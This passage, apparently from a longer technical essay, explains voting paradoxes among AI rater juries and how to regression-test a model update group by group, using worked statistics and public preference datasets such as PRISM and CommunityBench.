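As a remedy, the paper proposes assuming that each member votes yes with a probability equal to the threshold, so 75% for a three-quarters rule, which makes close votes common. It proves that, under a mild condition on the vote sizes, the ratio of any two members' influence approaches the ratio of their votes as the number of members grows and each one's share shrinks. In seven of the 16 New York counties with weighted voting, the ordinary index gave the largest town an undeserved veto. With the new index, the largest town's share of the votes was slightly below its population share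 in all 16.

This helps less when there are only a few groups. With three groups and a simple majority, barring exact ties, either one group decides everything or all three have equal influence. With four, D's index can be zero or a sixth, with nothing in between, so no choice of votes can match its 9% of the population. The developer could let a group's jurors vote separately instead of as a bloc. It could also pick one group by lottery to decide each question, with chances proportional to size. That would match influence to size exactly, but D would decide alone one time in eleven.

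### When extra votes backfire

AI juries usually rank several answers instead of voting yes or no, and that brings a different problem. Two conditions describe how a voting rule should behave when the electorate grows:

- **Participation:** nobody gets a worse result by voting than by staying away. A violation is called the no-show paradox.
- **Reinforcement:** if two separate groups of voters would each choose the same answer, they also choose it when they vote together.

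Copeland's method, which picks the answer with the most head-to-head wins, can violate both at once. Suppose eight jurors rank four answers, and then three more join who all rank P first.

| Jurors | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 2 | R, S, Q, P |
| 1 | S, R, Q, P |
| 1 | Q, P, R, S |
| 2 | Q, P, S, R |
| 1 | P, R, S, Q |
| 1 | P, S, R, Q |
| 3 (new) | P, Q, R, S |

Among the first eight jurors, P beats both R and S 5–3 and loses to Q 6–2. Q loses to both R and S 5–3, and R and S tie. P has two wins and the other answers have one each, so P is chosen.

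The three new jurors rank P first and Q second. Their votes cut Q's lead over P to 6–5 and turn Q's two defeats into 6–5 wins, so Q now beats every other answer. Adding three people who ranked P first has made P lose, even though the original eight jurors and the three new ones would both choose P as separate groups.

Instant runoff can't fail in quite this way. Extra first-place votes for the winner never cause its elimination, since they add no votes to any other answer while the winner remains. But voters can still get a worse result by voting than by abstaining. Suppose four jurors rank the answers P, Q, R, five rank them Q, R, P, and six rank them R, P, Q. P is eliminated first, and Q beats R by 9–6. If two more jurors join with the ranking P, Q, R, then Q is eliminated first and R beats P by 11–6, so the newcomers get their last choice instead of their second.

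H. Peyton Young proved in 1975 that any rule that satisfies reinforcement and treats all voters alike and all answers alike must be a scoring rule. A scoring rule gives each place in a ranking a fixed number of points, and may use further scoring rules to break ties. Borda count and plurality are scoring rules. They also satisfy participation, because a new ballot never gives an answer fewer points than one its voter likes less.

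Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more answers and enough voters, no rule can both satisfy participation and always choose the answer that beats every other head to head when there is one. His proof needed at least 25 voters. Felix Brandt, Christian Geist and Dominik Peters later lowered that to 12 and showed that 11 is too few, so the result applies to a jury of 30.

Borda count has its own weakness, because adding a near-copy of a losing answer can make that answer win. Suppose 18 jurors prefer P to Q and 12 prefer Q to P, so P wins. If the model also writes a near-copy of Q, which every juror ranks just below Q, then Q gets 42 points and P gets 36, so Q wins. Language models tend to produce clusters of similar answers, so Freedman chose instant runoff as the main rule.

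| Rule | Can voting backfire on a new group? | Satisfies reinforcement? | Can near-copies of an answer change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | No | Yes | Yes |
| Borda count | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copeland | Yes | No | Yes |
| Instant runoff | Yes | No | No |

If the electorate will keep growing, Borda count seems the better choice, provided the developer merges near-identical answers before the vote. This takes some judgment, but the developer can do it before knowing how anyone will vote. However, the participation criterion protects new jurors only if the jury grows. If the jury stays at 30, each new juror replaces an earlier one, and the result can also change because of who left.

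### Before the new group votes

A developer can check for these problems before the new group's votes count:

1. For each kind of yes-or-no decision, compute every group's chance of deciding the outcome, before and after the change. With 20 groups there are about a million combinations of votes, which a laptop can go through quickly.
2. Look for groups with no influence and for vetoes that nobody intended. If D can never decide anything, try a different threshold or let jurors vote separately. Repeat the calculation with thresholds one vote higher and lower, since a single vote can change everyone's influence.
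3. Rerun a random sample of past decisions with the new jurors included, keeping the candidate answers and the earlier jurors' rankings the same. Add prompts that the new group has named, because past questions came mostly from the earlier groups' users.
4. Wherever the winner changes, check whether most of the new jurors prefer the new winner to the old one. If they don't, their votes have backfired. If this happens in none of 300 randomly chosen decisions, the true rate is probably below 1%.
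5. If the jury has a fixed size, run the sample again with the departing jurors removed but the new ones not yet added. This separates the effect of losing earlier jurors from the effect of the newcomers' votes.
6. Choose the voting rule and thresholds using these checks, and publish them before the first real vote. Repeat the checks whenever a group joins, leaves, splits or changes size enough to gain or lose a seat.

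## Testing how each group fared after the change

Rerunning past votes shows which answers changed when group D joined, but not whether the members of A, B and C are still well served. When software engineers update a program, they rerun a fixed set of test cases to catch anything that has stopped working. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) applied this method, called regression testing, to language models. For a pluralistic system, the developer needs a separate result for each group.

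### Setting up the test

A test for one admission could run like this:

1. Before training on D's data, set aside some comparisons from every group, including D. Hold out whole people and whole prompts, since a model may do better on raters or prompts that it has already seen.
2. Record the old version's score for each group, meaning the share of held-out comparisons on which the model favours the answer that the person chose.
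3. Write down the largest drop that an earlier group should have to accept, and what will happen if a group drops further.
4. Train the new version and score it on the same comparisons, using the same reference model.
5. Run the two versions in parallel for a few weeks. Users keep getting the old version's answers, while members of each group compare both versions' answers to a sample of prompts without knowing which is which.
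6. Compare the results group by group, apply the rule from step 3, and keep the old version ready to restore.

Recorded choices take little effort to reuse. Because both versions are tested on the same choices, people who waver can't create a false difference between them. But an earlier model wrote the answers in those comparisons, so only the parallel run tests what the new version writes.

The limit in step 3 has to allow for any loss the combination rule is designed to impose on a group. Otherwise, a version that works as the developer intended would fail.

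### Measuring the change

The simplest measure is each group's score after the change minus its score before. Research on continual learning more often reports backward transfer, which *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) defined for a model that learns tasks in sequence. For groups, it is each earlier group's current score minus its score when it joined, averaged over the earlier groups. A negative value means that later training lowered earlier groups' scores on average.

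Suppose the groups joined one at a time, with these scores in per cent:

| Group | When it joined | Just before D joined | After D joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74 | 70 | 68 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 71 |
| C | 66 | 66 | 71 |

Backward transfer is (−6 + 1 + 5)/3, or zero, even though group A has lost 6 points. If A lost 2 points at each of three admissions, a limit of 3 points per admission would not have stopped the decline. The developer should also set a limit on each group's total loss since it joined.

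A group's own average can hide losses too. A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, which here means that the model no longer favours the answer a member chose. If the model is right on 700 of A's 1,000 comparisons both before and after the change, 60 negative flips could be hidden by 60 flips the other way. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides negative flips by all cases, which gives a rate of 6%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by only the cases that the old version got right, here 700, which gives 8.6%.

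Sheng and Lu studied six real updates of open models. Each update raised average accuracy by 4 to 29 points but also produced negative flips, which are problems the old model solved and the new one failed. In the five main comparisons, the old models had solved 121 to 296 problems from one programming test, and the new ones failed 17 to 40 of those. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips when an update's overall gain was small. Admitting a small group probably won't change the average much, so a developer should expect flips even when the average looks steady.

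The flips may also cluster by subject. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) gave two versions of the Qwen model the same 2,000 exam questions, ten times each. The newer version was 2.8 points more accurate overall, but it did reliably better on 15% of questions and reliably worse on 13%. In law, it got worse on more questions than it improved on.

A negative flip may be an unavoidable result of adding group D. But if group A's losses are about medication and its gains are about tone, its unchanged average is weak evidence that it is no worse off. Each group could name its most important prompts before the change, and the developer could set a stricter limit on negative flips for those prompts.

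Some flips are noise, because a model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. In a comparison of two Llama versions, Cacioli found that a single run missed 42% of the reliable changes, and that a quarter of the changes it flagged weren't reliable. Three answers per question were enough for fairly stable results.

### Why the lowest score falls by itself

A developer who follows the worst-case rule will want to report the score of the worst-served group. Sampling error distorts this score as it does the rule itself, so the score tends to fall as groups are added, even if no group is served any worse. If all groups have the same true score and each estimate has a standard error of 2 points, the lowest of five estimates will be 2.3 points below the true score on average, and the lowest of ten will be 3.1 points below. Going from five groups to ten therefore lowers the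 reported score by almost a point.

The same effect can make an ineffective repair look successful. If the developer picks the lowest-scoring of the ten groups, makes a change that doesn't help and measures again, the group's score will rise by about 3 points on average, because the bad luck that put it last is unlikely to repeat. A new group is especially likely to come last by chance because it has few comparisons. With 50 comparisons and a true score of 70%, the standard error of its measured score is 6.5 points.

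One remedy is to split each group's comparisons in half, use one half to find the worst-served group, and report that group's score on the other half. The before-and-after test works better if it compares each earlier group's score with its own past score instead of using the lowest score across groups.

### How many comparisons the test needs

If the two versions are tested on separate samples, each version needs about 4,400 independent judgments from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 47% at the usual 5% significance level. Few communities could supply that many.

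Scoring both versions on the same comparisons reduces the number a lot. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this whenever two models can answer the same questions, because some questions are easy or hard for both and that shared variation cancels out. Only the comparisons on which the versions disagree help to show which is better. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) uses this to calculate the smallest difference that a test can reliably detect, which is roughly

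2.8 × √(share of comparisons on which the versions disagree / number of comparisons)

| Versions disagree on | Comparisons needed to detect a 3-point drop | Smallest drop detectable with 400 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 440 | 3.1 points |
| 10% | 870 | 4.4 points |
| 20% | 1,740 | 6.3 points |
| 50% | 4,360 | 9.9 points |

When the versions disagree on 50% of comparisons, they agree no more often than two coin flips would, so pairing doesn't reduce the number of comparisons needed. An update that changes few answers needs fewer comparisons to test than one that changes many. D is the hardest group to test, because the update is meant to change the answers D gets and D has little data. If the versions disagree on 30% of D's 50 held-out comparisons, D would have to gain about 22 points for the test to detect the gain reliably.

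These numbers assume that comparisons are independent, but comparisons made by the same person are not. If each rater supplies 20 comparisons and the correlation between changes within a rater is only 0.05, the number of comparisons needed rises from 870 to about 1,700, which requires 85 raters. This correction can be large. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test.

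### Deciding whether to go back

A group can be worse off after the change even when a test finds no significant drop in its score. Suppose group A's score falls by 1 point on 870 comparisons, and the old and new versions disagree on 10% of them. The 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 3.1 points to a gain of 1.1. The drop isn't significant, but the data are still consistent with a 3-point loss.

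The rule from step 3 should therefore require evidence of safety. With a limit of 3 points, the developer could launch the new version if every earlier group's whole interval lies above −3, go back if any group's measured drop exceeds 3, and otherwise collect more data. This rule is harder to pass when there are many groups. If nothing has changed, each group has an 80% chance of passing with 870 comparisons, but ten groups would all pass only 11% of the time. Doubling the comparisons per group raises the chance that all ten pass to about 80%.

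Testing each group separately for significant changes has the opposite problem. With ten groups tested at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one seems to have changed when none has. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, uses Holm's procedure to correct for this. The result with the smallest p-value must be significant at the 0.5% level, the next at 0.56%, and so on until one fails. This is sensible when the developer wants to announce which groups gained or lost, but it makes real harm easier to miss, so I wouldn't use it to decide whether to reverse the change.

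Restoring the old version also takes away whatever D gained. A narrower remedy is to send only the riskiest prompts to the old version. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of requests, choosing them by signals such as the new model's confidence. In one of their three cases, the method caught 29% of the negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. The other two showed no clear net gain, because the old version also got some questions wrong that the new one would have got right. If the developer restores the old version completely, it should give D a date for the next attempt. Without a date, a failed test could become a refusal without reasons.

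### What existing datasets can test

A developer will usually have to collect its own comparisons, but public datasets can help it design the test. The dataset with the most groups, *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026), contains 12,149 questions from 6,919 Reddit communities, based on posts from December 2020 to September 2025. Given a description of a community, a model has to pick the comment the community liked best, predict how support was spread over the comments, write a reply in the community's style, or work out which community produced a pattern of votes.

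Lin and Wei tested 17 models, all since overtaken by newer ones. The best one picked the favourite comment from about four options 40% of the time. GPT-4o identified the right community 84% of the time, but it kept 92% of that accuracy when the researchers removed the votes, so it was mostly recognising the topic. Accuracy was lower for communities with few subscribers, which is a bad sign for small groups that join late.

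CommunityBench has fewer than two questions per community on average, so it can't show whether one community lost 3 points. Its measure of preference is also indirect. Reddit publishes only upvotes minus downvotes, so Lin and Wei had to estimate the separate counts. Some of the votes may come from people outside the community.

Three datasets cover several countries and record more about each person:

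| Dataset | People | Comparisons | When | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 in 75 countries | 27,172 | Published 2024 | Over 40% of people from the US or UK, 99% of comparisons in English |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | 233,319 | Published 2025 | No African, East Asian or Middle Eastern country |
| PLURAL | 2,000 in 20 countries | About 500,000, written by AI | Survey answers from 2017–2022 | 100 people per country, all text in English |

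The count for Community Alignment comes from the dataset's own paper, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), and is well below the 15,000 sometimes quoted. The paper also shows that a dataset can have varied raters and still miss their differences. PRISM's candidate answers came independently from 21 models and mostly expressed similar values. When the researchers trained models on these answers to favour particular values, the models performed close to chance. Asking one model to write four answers with deliberately different values raised the fine-tuned models' success rate to around 70–90%. Likewise, a regression test can't detect that the model has stopped serving A if no comparison offers the answer A wants.

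*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to turn interviews with nationally representative samples into prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. The dataset covers countries that others leave out. But it has about 250 comparisons per person, so a test for one country would have 25,000 comparisons from only 100 independent people. The interviews are also between four and nine years old, so opinions on some subjects may have changed.

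None of the three would help much with the Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian speakers in the earlier examples. Even recruiting new people can be difficult. Agarwal and colleagues hired 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan to judge their models, but the recruitment platform didn't have enough participants in Malaysia or Zimbabwe.

### Disagreement inside a group

Disagreement within a group limits how high its score can go, just as it limits how low its loss can go. A score of 58% is close to the maximum if Danish speakers split 60–40 on every prompt, but 70% is well below it if Icelandic speakers split 90–10. The developer can estimate a group's maximum score by asking several members the same question. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters each, whereas PRISM has one rater per prompt.

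Testing how each group fared requires keeping each person's answer, as *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends for preference datasets in general. How training handles disagreement among those answers can have large effects. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Training that preserved the raters' disagreement reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority votes.

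In the same study, men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did. If the raters for group A are mostly women before the change and mostly men afterwards, A's score could change even if the model's behavior doesn't. Having the same people rate both versions avoids this.

The test also covers only the groups the developer chose, so it could miss a large loss among Norwegian-speaking nurses if scores for Norwegian speakers as a whole hold steady. Testing every possible subgroup isn't practical. Splitting 870 comparisons by sex and five age bands leaves 87 in each part, too few to detect a drop smaller than about 9 points. Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to report each subgroup's size along with its score, so that readers can tell when a sample is small. A developer can also look for what the people who lost most have in common, then check whether the pattern holds for new people.

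A score can also stay steady while the kind of mistake changes. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) had five models judge loan applications and compared the results with a bank's past decisions. Two of the models had similar accuracy, 52.5% and 48.3%, but one approved 5.5% of applicants and the other 68%. The bank had also given weight to sex and foreign-worker status, so matching its decisions more closely would not necessarily have been an improvement.

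### Whether simulated people can stand in for real ones

The evidence is against relying on language models as substitute survey respondents, although they would make every sample size above affordable. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them fill in the same 68-item questionnaire about work. The best language model scored 0.81 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the structure of the human data. A simple statistical model fitted to other employees' answers scored 0.82, and the profiled employees' real answers scored 0.89.

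The models got the direction of most relationships right. Changing a profile from employee to manager, for example, shifted the answers by about as much as real employees' and managers' answers differ. But simulated people used a narrower range of answers than real ones, and the models produced significant effects on four of seven paths where the human data showed none. Telling the models about these biases or showing them real people's answers didn't eliminate these differences. The human sample had only 263 people from one country, so the exact scores may not apply in other settings.

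In a regression test, a simulator that gives too narrow a range of answers would hide disagreement inside a group, and one that invents effects could suggest that the update had harmed someone when it hadn't. A simulator built on a model similar to the one being tested may also miss the same problems, and its scores would then stay steady while real members became worse off.

Simulated respondents are useful for rehearsing the test, finding prompts on which groups might differ, and catching mistakes in the code before anyone pays for human judgments. The decision to launch or revert the change should rest on real people's choices. Simulation is hardest to check for groups that are difficult to recruit, where it will be most tempting, because those groups have the fewest real answers to compare it with.
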